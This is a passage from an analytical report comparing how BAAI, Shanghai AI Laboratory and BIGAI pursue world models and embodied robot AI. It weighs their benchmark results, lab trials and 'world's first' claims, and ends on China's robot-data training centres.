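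Two of Emu3.5's skills come closer to a world model in the narrow sense. In "world exploration", the user gives an instruction such as "go through the door", and the model generates the next view, so it is predicting the result of an action, although the action is given in words. In "embodied manipulation", it divides a long robot task into steps, and for each step it writes an instruction and generates an image of how the scene should look when the step is done. Another system has to work out how to move the arm.

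The best-documented results are again for images. On the image-editing test ImgEdit, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, Emu3.5 scored 4.41, ahead of 4.28 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. BAAI also reports "clear superiority" over the Google model in exploration and manipulation, but Google built that model to generate and edit images, so it is a weak baseline for predicting what happens next. For tasks that mix images and text, BAAI used an automatic preference judge, which may well rate an attractive image above a physically correct one.

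A more useful result is that, during training, Emu3.5's prediction loss fell steadily on nine held-out datasets, including one for world exploration. This may be what BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, meant when he said that the model got better at predicting physical events as it grew. However, the loss is an average over many tokens, so it can also fall because the model gets better at drawing visual details such as tablecloths.

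BAAI also made Emu3.5 generate images about 20 times faster by having it predict each image's tokens in parallel. A robot that compares several possible futures before each movement would need that kind of speed, and probably much more.

### RoboBrain plans for robots

While the Emu team worked on general models, another BAAI team was building a "brain" for robots. *RoboBrain: A Unified Brain Model for Robotic Manipulation from Abstract to Concrete* (2025) describes a model that turns an abstract instruction, such as "make tea", into concrete steps, places to grip and paths for the hand.

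RoboBrain 2.0 combined an image encoder with a language model. According to the *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025), BAAI first trained it on spatial and temporal understanding, then on embodied tasks, and finally on reasoning in steps. BAAI tested it on public benchmarks for spatial reasoning, planning, and feedback over time. Good scores on such tests show that a model can work out what a robot should do, but the robot may still fail to carry it out.

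*RoboBrain 2.5* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added three-dimensional reasoning and "temporal value estimation", which estimates how far a task has progressed. If a robot has put away three of four cups, the estimate should be high, and if it then knocks one over, the estimate should fall. The robot can use this estimate to notice a mistake and try again. The estimate covers only what has already happened, whereas a world model has to predict that the cup will fall before the robot moves.

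This series faces strong competition from general-purpose models. In November 2026, BAAI used its REAL evaluation system to test 30 models on embodied reasoning, with 13,262 questions from 27 public benchmarks. 网易's *66款模型大横评！物理AI竟有这么多认知盲区？* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon came first with 75.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 71.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 70.8. 周加琦's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that RynnBrain 1.1, a specialised embodied model with 122 billion parameters, came 18th with 49.5. Specialised training for robots evidently doesn't make up for a weaker base model, at least on written questions.

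In an interview with 界面新闻 (2026), *对话智源研究院王仲远*, Wang answers that the general models are too slow and expensive to run a robot. He says they can take minutes or tens of minutes over one task, and that if the robot's brain is in the cloud, a brief network fault could cost a factory tens of millions of yuan. This is a good reason to want a smaller model on the robot itself, but it doesn't show that the smaller model has to be a world model.

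### Physis and Orca move to physical states

BAAI presented Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca together in June 2026. Inverse Matrix, a start-up incubated by BAAI, most likely built Physis, which is meant to be a general base model for robots, industry, simulation and science. Orca applies the same idea to a robot's brain.

According to TMTPost, Physis takes in video, depth images, 3D point clouds, and force and touch readings, and converts them into "physical-state tokens". It then predicts the next physical state instead of the next frame. A depth image records how far away each point is, and a point cloud gives the positions of many points on the surfaces of objects. In principle, these inputs let the model learn directly about distance and contact, which Emu3.5 had to infer from ordinary pictures.

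The evidence for the first version consisted of demonstrations. 董 reports that Wang showed realistic refraction of light, long-term memory and learning of laws in complex physical systems. In another example, an object left the scene and came back, and a clock still showed the correct elapsed time. These were sensible choices, but demonstrations don't show how often the model fails.

Orca adds outputs that a robot can use. TMTPost describes a closed loop in which the model represents the scene, predicts how it will change and interacts with it, producing language, images and decisions about actions at the same time. BAAI trained it partly on first-person recordings of people interacting with objects. The launch coverage says it can support robots working for long periods in logistics and hotels, but gives no success rate, hours worked or comparison with a VLA, which are the figures that matter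 most for a model meant to do a job.

Figures for Physis-V1-Preview came out in November. It was trained on 1.2 million hours of data, or about 137 years, which is roughly a sixth of the footage in Emu3.5's corpus. It has about a seventeenth as many parameters as Emu3.5, possibly by design, since a small model is easier to run on a robot. 周 reports that it ranked first among the tested models on 11 measures, but doesn't name the measures or the other models. Until BAAI names them, the result is hard to interpret.

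BAAI launched another system, Innata-0, on the same day. It combines a software agent that plans and checks the work with a world action model. The model has three parts, with 8 billion parameters for understanding the scene, 8 billion for predicting it, and 1 billion for generating movement and touch. Innata-0 came first on 9 of 18 benchmarks for embodied understanding. It also scored 67.63 on WorldArena 2.0, a test of world prediction, which was the highest score among open models.

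In June, Wang, BAAI's director, told Qiu that the fashionable world action models, which join video to actions, did not fully count as world models. Innata-0's success is therefore slightly awkward for BAAI, because it is a model of this type and has the institute's clearest published score for predicting the world. However, Innata-0 also handles touch and has a separate part for understanding.

### How the shared representation is meant to work

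Wang calls BAAI's approach, which combines language with compressed visual prediction, a possible fifth route to a world model. The central idea is to encode everything the robot perceives in one "latent space", a shared internal code made of lists of numbers. Qiu compares this space to scrap paper on which the model makes notes in its own shorthand.

An example that 北京日报 used to introduce Physis shows what this would involve. A girl is asleep with her bedroom door open, and someone is washing dishes noisily in the kitchen. Her father waves a hand, and her mother understands and closes the bedroom door. A robot in the mother's place would go through these steps:

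1. Encoders turn the camera images, the sounds and any spoken words into the shared code, z.
2. The model combines z with what it remembers, including that the girl is asleep.
3. It predicts the state that would follow from closing the bedroom door, and from other actions such as closing the kitchen door.
4. Separate decoders turn the chosen result into whatever the robot needs, such as an explanation in words, a picture of the expected scene or a movement of the arm.
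5. The robot acts, checks what happened and updates z.

The interviews leave unclear whether the model takes actions as input, produces them as output, or both. Wang told 邱 that the model should foresee several futures and choose the best, like the Marvel hero Doctor Strange. That requires the action as an input, as in p(s_next | s, a). But Wang also told TMTPost that a decoder turns the shared code into an action, which is then an output. A system can do both if one part proposes actions and another tests them. If it only decodes an action directly, however, the robot isn't comparing futures and works more like a VLA.

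Video generators also use compression. Sora, for example, generates video in a compressed code and then decodes it into pixels. That code is good enough if the finished video looks right, but BAAI wants a code that also predicts forces, distances and the results of actions. Suppose two closed boxes look identical, but one is full of books. After lifting both, a robot with a force sensor could store their weights in the shared code and grip the heavy one more firmly next time. A model trained only on video might detect that someone is straining to lift a box, but it would never get a measurement of the weight.

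LeCun's approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is closer to BAAI's. It also predicts a compressed code, but training compares codes with codes and never needs to rebuild the picture. Put simply, with E as the encoder and P as the predictor:

- JEPA: make P(E(now), action) close to E(next)
- Shared code with decoders: make D(P(E(now), action)) match the words, images or movements that actually follow

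If a JEPA encoder gives every scene the same code, its predictions are always perfect but useless, so researchers need special training methods to prevent this. Training with a decoder also prevents it, because a decoder can't rebuild both a kitchen and a car park from the same code. However, an image decoder pushes the encoder to keep visual detail that JEPA can discard, such as the pattern on a tablecloth. The second line is a reconstruction from Wang's description, since BAAI has not given Orca's exact training loss in the interviews.

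Wang objects to JEPA on the grounds that a change in visual codes is not the same as a change in physical laws. That is true, but BAAI's shared code is also a list of numbers that changes over time. Adding touch and force data gives the model better evidence about physics but doesn't guarantee that it learns physics. Wang's objection that JEPA leaves out language is stronger. Wang agrees with LeCun that language models have serious limits, but argues that language carries the physical common sense people have accumulated, so giving it up would be a waste.

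Zhu Jun, the founder of the video company Shengshu, told 科技日报 that a simple unified architecture handles such different kinds of data poorly, because huge amounts of ordinary video can outweigh the few precise recordings of actions. Zhu has a commercial reason to say this, since Shengshu sells a design that keeps the data types partly separate. But Innata-0 also has separate parts for understanding, prediction and action, which suggests that BAAI ran into a similar problem or at least expected to.

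### Testing BAAI's four requirements

Wang says a genuine world model has to meet four requirements. These requirements are useful because a model could fail any one of them and still produce beautiful video. The table shows each requirement with the closest test in REAL and the results BAAI has shown for Physis or Orca.

| Requirement | Wang's example | Nearest REAL test | Shown for Physis or Orca |
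|---|---|---|---|
| Physical correctness | Light bends in water, and pigs don't fly | Understanding of physical laws in generated video | Demonstration of refraction |
| Traceable effects of actions | A falling bottle spills only if the lid is off | Understanding of cause and effect in generated video | No measurement reported |
| Consistency over long periods | A clock keeps running while the camera looks away | Short-term memory in the reasoning test | Demonstration with a clock |
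| Generality | One model serves robots, simulation and science | None covering all three | No measurement reported |

The first REAL leaderboard for world models tested 16 video generators on 1,113 tasks. Another model scored the videos, and people checked the scores. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, came first with only 53.32 points. BAAI found that the models were weak at physical laws, cause and effect, and reasoning about space. *The Flip Test* (2026) states a similar finding in its subtitle, "Video World Models Fail to Learn the World State". Both results support Wang's claim that making videos and modelling the world are different skills, though they don't show that BAAI's alternative is better.

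In June, Wang told 北京商报 (*物理AI有了新考场*, 2026) that existing tests concentrated on video generation, which wasn't the core ability of a base world model. Five months later, BAAI's own world-model leaderboard also tested video generation. A model that predicts physical states without rendering them as video would need an added decoder to take this test, and the decoder might lower its score.

BAAI promises to be "only a referee, not a player" in REAL, and the reports on the first results give no scores for Physis or Orca. Leaving out its own models would be fair to competitors, but the most ambitious evaluation of physical AI in China may then not test BAAI's central claim. Another laboratory could test that claim using the same questions.

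The embodied-reasoning test shows why the third requirement matters. On average, models scored 83.8 for understanding science but 37.8 for short-term memory. Knowing physics won't help a robot much if it loses track of what has just happened, such as whether it has turned off a tap.

Wang's clock example could easily become a proper test. Suppose a tap adds 20 millilitres of water to a bottle each second while the camera is turned away. After 10 seconds, the bottle should contain 200 millilitres more. A tester could vary the flow, the bottle and the length of the gap, and report the model's average error. This test would be harder to pass by accident than showing a clock at the right time, because the model couldn't rely on having seen thousands of ordinary clocks.

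Testing whether a model can predict the effects of actions requires pairs of trials. A tester would start from the same scene twice, have the robot act differently each time, and check whether the model predicted both results. A model that makes only passive forecasts would predict the same result both times. Wang suggested to 邱 that the most direct check of generality is whether a robot can finish tasks outside its training data. This is a good test for robots, but it would not test the claims about industry and science.

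Scores on any of these tests would still need to be confirmed in real workplaces. Wang told 界面新闻 that a model's success rate can drop from 90% on a leaderboard to 10% in a real setting, and that leaderboard gaming is common in physical AI. By that standard, coming first on 11 unnamed measures is a modest achievement. Inverse Matrix's co-founder, Chen Boyuan, said at the launch event in November that physical AI was at the start of a 100-kilometre marathon.

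### The "world's first" claims

BAAI and the press have called several of these models the first of their kind in the world, but their accounts don't always agree. 北京日报 calls Emu3.5, from 2025, the first native multimodal world model, while TMTPost and 董 give that title to Emu3 and Emu3.5 together.

Developers had already built both world models and natively multimodal models by 2024, so neither part of the title was new. The combination wasn't clearly new either. In February 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Large World Model, which predicted tokens of text, images and video with a single Transformer. It started from an existing language model, so BAAI could argue that Emu3, which it trained from scratch, was more "native". But Emu3.5 started from Qwen3, so it wouldn't qualify by that standard.

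Physis-v0.1 has been described more boldly, as "the world's first general world foundation model". CGTN attributed this description to BAAI, while 北京日报 and 科技日报 repeated it as fact. But Nvidia had released Cosmos, a platform of "world foundation models", in January 2025. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists these as open models for robots and self-driving cars. *MoWorld* (2026) cites PAN, which its developers presented in November 2025 as a model for "general, interactable, and long-horizon world simulation". Nvidia's Cosmos 3, an "omnimodal" version listed in *PhiZero* (2026), dates from the same month as Physis.

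A promotional article in 机器之心, *比英伟达早，大晓Kairos原生一体化世界模型定义物理AI新路线* (2026), says a competing Chinese robotics company, 大晓, released Kairos, a world model that combines understanding, generation and prediction, in December 2025. The company mainly wanted to show that Kairos came before Nvidia's model, but that date would also put it six months ahead of Physis.

BAAI can defend its claim that Physis was first by narrowing the definition of a world foundation model. If such a model has to predict physical states in a shared code, use touch and force as well as vision, and serve several fields, most of these earlier systems probably don't qualify. But Physis would also have to meet that definition, and BAAI has not yet published a test showing that it serves several fields. Physis may be the first attempt at a particular kind of general world model, which is a narrower claim than being the first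 general world model.

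## The different routes of Shanghai AI Laboratory and BIGAI

Like BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BIGAI want AI that understands the physical world, but each is taking a different approach. The Shanghai lab is training robots to carry out scientific experiments, while BIGAI is developing a simulated child with needs and values of its own. The three labs disagree about what data such an AI needs, what it should learn and how to test it.

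### Shanghai's theory of world models

The Shanghai lab published its theory before its models. In July 2026, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defined a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing power. In *让机器人学会「看水倒没倒满」有多难？*, the technology outlet AI科技评论 (2026) uses a glass of water to explain why compression is needed. The water's behaviour involves flow, contact and heat, and a robot that tried to calculate all of these would miss its chance to act.

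The lab wants a world model to accept every kind of sensor data, including data that arrives at different rates, and to work from a partial view. For example, if a robot's arm blocks the camera while the robot fills a flask, the model has to work out the water level from how much the robot has already poured.

The roadmap also claims that the variety of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise, and that a better architecture or more computing can't raise this limit. It argues that only the internet has enough variety, so developers should start with web video, filter it and supplement it with simulation, and finish with a small set of robot recordings. The order is sensible, but the limit is an assumption. The 2022 study cited to support it examined how to divide computing between a language model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, and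 did not compare architectures for robots.

### How InternW0 predicts and acts

The lab already had a range of embodied AI tools. Its Intern Robotics project offers software for simulation, manipulation, navigation and humanoid control, and its earlier models include a VLA called InternVLA-M1. *InternW0* (2026), published in September, describes a world action model, the lab's first model built on the new theory.

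InternW0 takes in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. A large "video expert" predicts what the camera will see over about six seconds, and a smaller "action expert" uses this forecast to produce movements in chunks of about one second.

Both experts learn by removing noise, a method called flow matching. During training, the system mixes the correct answer x₀ with random noise ε in a proportion τ, and the model has to predict the difference v between the noise and the answer:

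x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τε  
v = ε − x₀

Suppose the correct movement is 10 centimetres, the noise is 2 and τ is 0.75. The mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and the model should predict v = 2 − 10 = −8. Subtracting τ × v from the mixture gives 4 − 0.75 × (−8) = 10, the correct movement. When the robot is working, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps.

The overall loss is the sum of the video error and the movement error. Videos of people contain no robot commands, so they train only the video expert. Robot recordings train both experts, and the movement error also updates the video expert, which pushes it to represent details that matter for control.

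For tasks that depend on contact, the lab adds force and touch readings in a later round of training. The action expert then predicts the movement, the forces and the touch signal at each step. This helps with jobs such as fitting a disposable tip to a pipette, where a camera can show that the two are lined up but not whether the tip is on firmly.

However, InternW0's video expert makes its forecast without taking the robot's proposed movements as input. The action expert finds movements that fit the forecast, so the robot can't compare a fast grab with a slow one. The lab's general formula for its world models does include candidate actions, so InternW0 implements only part of that formula.

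InternW0 is fast because it can reuse a video forecast for several chunks of movement. A small network adjusts the stored forecast to the latest camera image, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a new video each time. The action expert takes about 61 milliseconds per update on a gaming graphics card, roughly a third of the time of the competing model Fast-WAM. The 61 milliseconds don't include generating the video forecast, which happens in the background.

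### What happened in the laboratory

The lab tested InternW0 on five real tasks, with 15 trials of each. In the pipetting task, a robot arm with a dexterous hand had to pick up a pipette, fit a tip, draw up liquid, release it into a test tube, and then eject the tip and put the pipette back. The comparison models were π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, and a version of Fast-WAM that had not trained on a large robot dataset beforehand. Converted from percentages, the numbers of trials that got through each step were:

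| Step | InternW0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and turn the pipette | 13 | 14 | 7 |
| Fit the tip | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Draw up liquid | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Release liquid | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Eject tip and return pipette | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The lab reports a "progress rate" of 65.3% for InternW0 and 46.7% for π0.5. These figures are averages over all the steps, so they are higher than the share of trials the robot finished. It finished 7 of 15 trials with InternW0 and 5 of 15 with π0.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

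Nearly all of InternW0's advantage came from fitting the pipette tip. It succeeded in 10 of the 13 trials that reached this step, compared with 6 of 14 for π0.5. The lab's description of the failures suggests that InternW0 did better because it adjusted the pipette in response to contact forces, while π0.5 kept pushing down until the pipette slipped from its grip. After this step, InternW0 failed in 3 of its 10 remaining trials and π0.5 in 1 of 6.

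Force sensing probably helped, but the models also differ in architecture and training. A better test would compare InternW0 with and without the force signals. The role of touch is even less clear, because the lab credits the pipetting results to force control and lists touch sensing among its plans for future models. The results for the "quantitative pipetting" task count completed steps and don't give the volume error in microlitres.

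The other scientific task was to prepare a solution for making a metal-organic framework, a porous material that can store gases. The robot had to pour liquid through a funnel, move the flask to a stirrer, insert a stopper and switch the stirrer on, in 15 steps. InternW0 completed the sequence in 4 of 15 trials, π0.5 in 1 and Fast-WAM in none. InternW0 handled the transparent glassware well, inserting the stopper in 10 trials, but 6 of those failed at the stirrer's buttons, which required millimetre precision. The task covers only the preparation of the solution, although the paper's abstract calls it a synthesis workflow.

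On simpler tasks, InternW0 put 82.7% of industrial parts into the right boxes, against 53.1% for π0.5, but the two tied at making sandwiches, with 11 successes each.

In simulation, InternW0 scored 98.6% on LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for one robot arm. InternVLA-M1 had scored 95.9% and the best competing model 98.5%, so LIBERO leaves little room to separate good models. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for two arms, InternW0 scored 93.1%, behind ABot-M0.5 at 94.1%.

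In a harder version of RoboTwin, models train only in tidy scenes and are then tested both in tidy scenes and in ones with different backgrounds, lighting and clutter. InternW0 succeeded in 68.0% of the altered scenes, almost the same as the 67.9% for GigaBrain-0.7, a model from the start-up GigaAI. The lab emphasises its larger lead in the average score, but nearly all of that lead comes from the tidy scenes, where InternW0 scored 83.2% and GigaBrain-0.7 scored 66.8%.

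All these simulation scores came after training on demonstrations of the tasks. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) shows how much the demonstrations matter. Without them, π0.5 succeeded in only 1.06% of RoboTwin trials, compared with 79.75% when the Shanghai lab tested it after training. The best model tested without demonstrations reached 13.94%. Today's robot models can learn a new task from examples, but they are still poor at doing one without them, which is closer to what AGI would require.

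### InternW0-Δ learns from the future without drawing it

The lab released a second model, InternW0-Δ, in October 2026. The Shanghai newspaper 新闻晨报 (2026) reported in *从“看懂世界”到“预演下一步”* that it combines vision, force and touch and performs pipetting, but those are features of InternW0. The newspaper seems to have mixed up the two models.

InternW0-Δ addresses a different problem, the burden of generating a video forecast while the robot is working. According to 网易's *InternW0-Δ* (2026), the model receives real future frames during training and learns to store useful hints about what usually happens next, which the lab calls a "causal imprint". In use, it receives only present and past images and produces movements without generating any video.

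For example, a training video might show a hand closing around a cup and then lifting it. The model learns to associate the closing hand with the coming lift. When a robot's hand later closes around a cup, the imprint represents the likely lift, although the model doesn't generate an image of it. The word "causal" is too strong for what this method guarantees, because a model can learn what usually follows an event without learning what caused it.

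The lab trained the model on more than 20,000 hours of open data, almost three times as much as InternW0. It also built in Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.2 and a separate image-and-language model that helps match the instruction to the scene. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, it tested the contribution of each part:

| Version of the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With Qwen3.5-2B as the image-and-language model | 60.37% |
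| With RynnBrain1.1-2B instead | 69.08% |
| Also learns how future frames change | 70.80% |
| Also learns the video expert's internal description of the future | 76.45% |
| Also learns geometry and motion from a "teacher" model | 78.37% |

Learning to predict the future added 7.4 percentage points in total, which is good evidence for the lab's idea. But switching to a vision-language model trained for robots added more, 8.7 points, since a good forecast doesn't help a robot that reaches for the wrong object.

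Using a teacher model to teach the system geometry helped only when the lab chose the right teacher. With two other teacher models, the system scored 76.15% and 73.63%, both below the 76.45% it achieved without a teacher.

Other researchers question whether robots should skip the video forecast. *Open-HumanWAM* found that its model did better in both familiar and altered scenes when it generated the future video before choosing a movement, but this doubled the number of computing steps the model had to run in sequence. That delay may be acceptable for a robot stacking boxes, but not for one catching a falling pipette. The two labs used different models and tests, so their results don't show which method is better.

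*DFM-WAM* (2026) lists the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, as a co-author of the InternW0-Δ paper in its references, a sign that the work matters to the lab's leadership.

### Why a science lab wants robots

A robot that can run experiments would fill a gap in Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on AI for science. In February 2026, the lab released Intern-S1-Pro, a science model with a trillion parameters. According to *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it uses about 22 billion of them at a time. A model like this can suggest a new protein or material, but someone still has to make and test it.

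The lab's science platform, 书生·端砚, is supposed to complete this loop. In Xinhua's description, a researcher sets a goal for changing a protein, several models propose designs, and software selects the most promising. Robots and automated equipment then test them, and the results feed into the next round. The platform already covers some work in life sciences and materials. The lab's paper on InternW0 describes a platform called InkStone, where a science model plans the work and InternW0 carries it out. This is almost certainly the same platform, since 端砚 is a type of inkstone.

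Laboratory work has other advantages for a state research institute because protocols are already written down, instruments can measure whether an experiment worked, and an experiment may be valuable even if it takes many hours. The lab collected 275 hours of first-person video of people pipetting, weighing and titrating, and video this detailed would be hard to find on YouTube.

In a small test, adding about 50 hours of this video to 50 hours of robot data raised the success rate in RoboTwin's altered scenes from 13.7% to 22.0%. This shows that human video can help a robot, but not that laboratory video in particular helped, since the comparison model had half as much data in total and RoboTwin's scenes are not set in a laboratory.

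The main argument against using a dexterous hand is that biology labs already have machines that pipette liquid between trays of tiny wells all day without a hand or a world model. A more general robot would be useful for instruments designed for people and for experiments that change too often to justify a special machine, but it would have to be far more reliable than InternW0. If each pipetting cycle had a 7 in 15 chance of success, the chance of completing ten in a row would be about 1 in 2,000.

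The lab's work on robots thus fits Zhou's idea of a "specialised generalist". It is also more useful to the lab's science programme than work on a towel-folding robot would be. But this is an argument for building laboratory robots, and an AI could also give its experimental plan to a human technician.

### The safety roadmap

In September 2025, a year before the lab released InternW0, its researchers and colleagues at East China Normal University and Tsinghua published *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Embodied AI*. They warned that robots could injure people, damage property or break social norms, and that developers were making robots more capable without making them correspondingly safer.

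The roadmap proposes five levels of safe and trustworthy embodied AI, L1 to L5, and ten principles. It also examines the risks at four stages of a robot's operation. For example, a robot asked to clear a laboratory bench could misunderstand which bottles to remove, fail to notice that one is open, plan a route past a flame, or drop a bottle despite having a safe plan. Fixing one of these problems might not fix the others, so the roadmap calls for developers to consider the robot, its surroundings and their interaction as one system.

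This fits Zhou's wider view that safety and capability should advance together. The lab calls this the "45-degree law", after a line that rises equally on both axes. The law is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for measuring safety and capability.

The lab has put a little of this into practice in its robot models. InternW0 yields when it meets resistance, which is a safety feature and also helps it fit pipette tips. Fast-WAM bent the pipette in the same test. The science platform also uses an independent AI agent to check references, calculations and results, according to Xinhua. This protects mainly against bad science, not laboratory accidents.

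However, the InternW0 experiments measure only success and progress. They don't count how often the robot pushed too hard or spilled something, or test whether it would refuse a dangerous instruction. They also don't give InternW0 a level from L1 to L5. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that the most important failures may never appear in the training data. A laboratory could stage some of these failures safely, for instance by replacing the acid with coloured water and moving a dummy hand into the robot's path.

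### BIGAI's bet on small data

BIGAI's founder, Zhu Songchun, has a very different view of data. He thinks intelligence should mean doing "big tasks" with "small data", and contrasts a parrot, which repeats what it has heard, with a crow that drops nuts on a road for cars to crack and waits for the traffic lights before collecting them. The crow does this without having been shown a million examples. In Zhu's view, it understands cause and effect, and hunger motivates it.

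The crow is a less convincing example than it seems. Evolution shaped its brain over millions of years, which is a form of learning that a new AI system starts without. People may also read too much into the crow's behavior. *Crows Do Not Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers* (Cristol et al., 1997) tested whether crows in California use cars to crack walnuts, and found that the birds were no more likely to drop walnuts when a car was coming. Crows in Japan may be cleverer, but a film can't settle whether a crow understands traffic or whether an AI agent understands what it is doing.

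*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which Song-Chun Zhu co-wrote, sets out the technical programme. "Dark" refers to things that matter in a scene but don't appear in the pixels, by analogy with dark matter. The paper lists five: what objects are for, how physics will affect them, what people intend, what causes what, and what people value. A camera can show a stool under a crooked picture, but an agent also needs to know that standing on the stool would let it reach the picture, and that someone might want the picture straight.

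In BIGAI's design, an agent's values give it goals. Ignoring many details, the agent chooses the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ gᵢ(a) − effort(a)

Here gᵢ is how much the action would satisfy a particular need, such as food or tidiness, and wᵢ is how important that need is to the agent. Suppose milk has spilled on the floor. Wiping it up would improve tidiness by 4 and take an effort of 5, while eating a biscuit would reduce hunger by 3 and take an effort of 1. If tidiness has a weight of 3 and hunger a weight of 2, wiping scores 3 × 4 − 5 = 7 and eating scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so the agent wipes the floor. If the weight of hunger rises to 4, eating scores 11 and the milk has to wait. (These numbers are invented.)

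A planner like the one in V-JEPA 2 needs a person to supply the goal, whereas an agent with built-in values can find its own. The agent's designers can also, at least in principle, read the weight assigned to each need and see why it made a particular choice. But they have to decide which needs to include and how much each one should count. A household robot that rates tidiness highly might throw away a child's half-finished drawing.

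Zhu and colleagues at UCLA and BIGAI have studied how a machine could learn some of these weights from people. *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a team of robot scouts explored a dangerous area. The robots proposed and explained plans, and used the player's feedback to estimate how much the player cared about goals such as saving time and exploring more ground. The robots and players reached a shared understanding during the game. But the game had only a few goals, which the robots knew in advance. Finding out what matters to someone in an ordinary home is much harder, because people would struggle to list their goals themselves.

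### Tongtong and the Tong Test

BIGAI presented Tongtong (also written Tong Tong) in Beijing in January 2024. In demonstrations, Tongtong straightened a crooked picture, fetched a stool when the picture was out of reach, and wiped up spilled milk with a towel without being told to. BIGAI compared its abilities with those of a child of three or four. In April it presented version 2.0, with better language, movement and social skills, and raised the comparison to a child of five or six.

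BIGAI thus raised Tongtong's age by about two years in three months, but hasn't raised it since. Age is an awkward measure for AI because an AI system's abilities may not develop together as a child's do. A child who can explain why a friend is sad can usually also recognise an upside-down cup, but an AI system may do the first and fail the second. For the same reason, a chatbot that passes a law exam isn't equivalent to a 25-year-old lawyer.

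The institute's alternative to an age is the Tong Test. Peng, Han and colleagues proposed it in *The Tong Test* (2023), arguing that a test of AGI should take place in a simulated world where the agent interacts with objects and people. They want it to look for five characteristics:

- the ability to handle an unlimited range of tasks
- the ability to set itself new tasks
- values that agree with those of people
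- an understanding of cause and effect
- a body, real or simulated

The test covers five kinds of ability (vision, language, cognition, movement and learning) and values ranging from physical needs to concern for society. It rates agents on five levels. The simulator generates new tasks, so developers can't simply train an agent on the answers, as they can with a fixed list of questions.

The Tong Test's design has advantages over the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. A machine that converses well could pass the Turing test even if it couldn't do a physical task such as finding a towel. The Tong Test also checks whether an agent notices that something needs doing, which most robot benchmarks don't, because they begin with an instruction.

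It is harder to score, though. If an agent ignores the spilled milk, it may not have noticed it, or it may give tidiness a low weight. An examiner would have to know the agent's values to tell the difference, or else decide which values are correct. The number of tasks can also be misleading. A simulator can produce a thousand tasks by putting the towel in a thousand places, but they all test much the same skill.

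Independent checks of Tongtong have been limited, and few researchers elsewhere have adopted the test. An outside examiner could, for example, remove every towel and see whether Tongtong uses a T-shirt, or make the towels waterproof and see whether it stops using them. Success would be evidence of causal understanding, because an agent that had only learned to associate milk with towels would keep wiping with the waterproof towels.

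### Three labs, three kinds of evidence

The routes of the three labs differ as follows:

| | BAAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory | BIGAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Very large amounts of video, plus recordings of people and physical sensor data | Robot recordings, simulation and a little laboratory video | Few examples, simulated surroundings and knowledge supplied by designers |
| Objective | Predict the next physical state | Predict future scenes and produce the robot's movements | Choose goals and actions that satisfy needs and values |
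| Main evidence | Demonstrations and rankings | Success rates in simulation and on real tasks | Demonstrations and an equivalent child's age |

InternW0 trained on 7,234 hours of recordings, nearly half of them from simulation, while BAAI's Physis-V1-Preview used 1.2 million hours. Zhu would probably see both figures as signs that the other labs are building "parrots". However, BIGAI's "small data" agent still starts with a lot of information, because its designers build knowledge into its surroundings and values by hand. AI researchers have often found that such knowledge helps at first, but that systems that learn from more data eventually do better. Robotics could be an exception because its data is so expensive.

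BAAI and the Shanghai lab are closer to each other than to BIGAI. Both want a compressed internal description of the world that different decoders can turn into pictures or movements, and both have built on Alibaba's models. But BAAI is more committed to world models. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, told 界面新闻 that BAAI no longer researches pure language models and that its future is in world base models. The Shanghai lab's robot models are one part of a science programme that would continue without them. Wang's doubts about world action models would apply to InternW0 too.

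Shanghai AI Laboratory makes the narrowest claim and has the best evidence for it. Its robots completed some real laboratory tasks, and its paper reports how many times they failed. BAAI and BIGAI make larger claims about physical intelligence and AGI but have much less evidence for them so far.

The spilled milk example shows how differently the labs define the problem. BAAI's model would have to predict where the milk will spread, Shanghai's would have to move the towel, and BIGAI's would have to decide that the floor needs wiping. A useful household robot needs all three abilities, so a government could reasonably fund all three labs. However, the labs' own histories explain these differences better than a deliberate division of labour under a national technical plan would. BIGAI follows ideas that Zhu brought from UCLA, the Shanghai lab's robots serve its work in science, and BAAI moved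 into world models from multimodal AI.

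## Shared robot data, training centres and standards

Every route to physical intelligence requires recordings of physical work, which hardly anyone made until recently. Developers of language models could start from the text already online, by one estimate about 300 trillion tokens, but robot developers have to produce most of their data themselves. China's main response has been to build training centres (训练场), where staff steer robots through household chores and factory jobs for hours at a time. In *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, counted more than 70 such centres in operation at the end of June 2026, with another 46 planned or under construction.

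### Why robot data is scarce

Pictures alone often aren't enough, as with the pipette tips in the Shanghai lab's tests. To learn to push a plug into a socket, a robot needs records of what it saw, how hard it pushed and how its joints moved, all from the same moments. An online video of a person plugging in a kettle contains only the pictures.

A recording also tends to work on only one kind of robot. An arm with six joints can't replay the joint angles of an arm with seven, and a two-fingered gripper can't copy a five-fingered hand. MERICS notes that the industry has standardised little of its hardware or software, which makes datasets hard to share.

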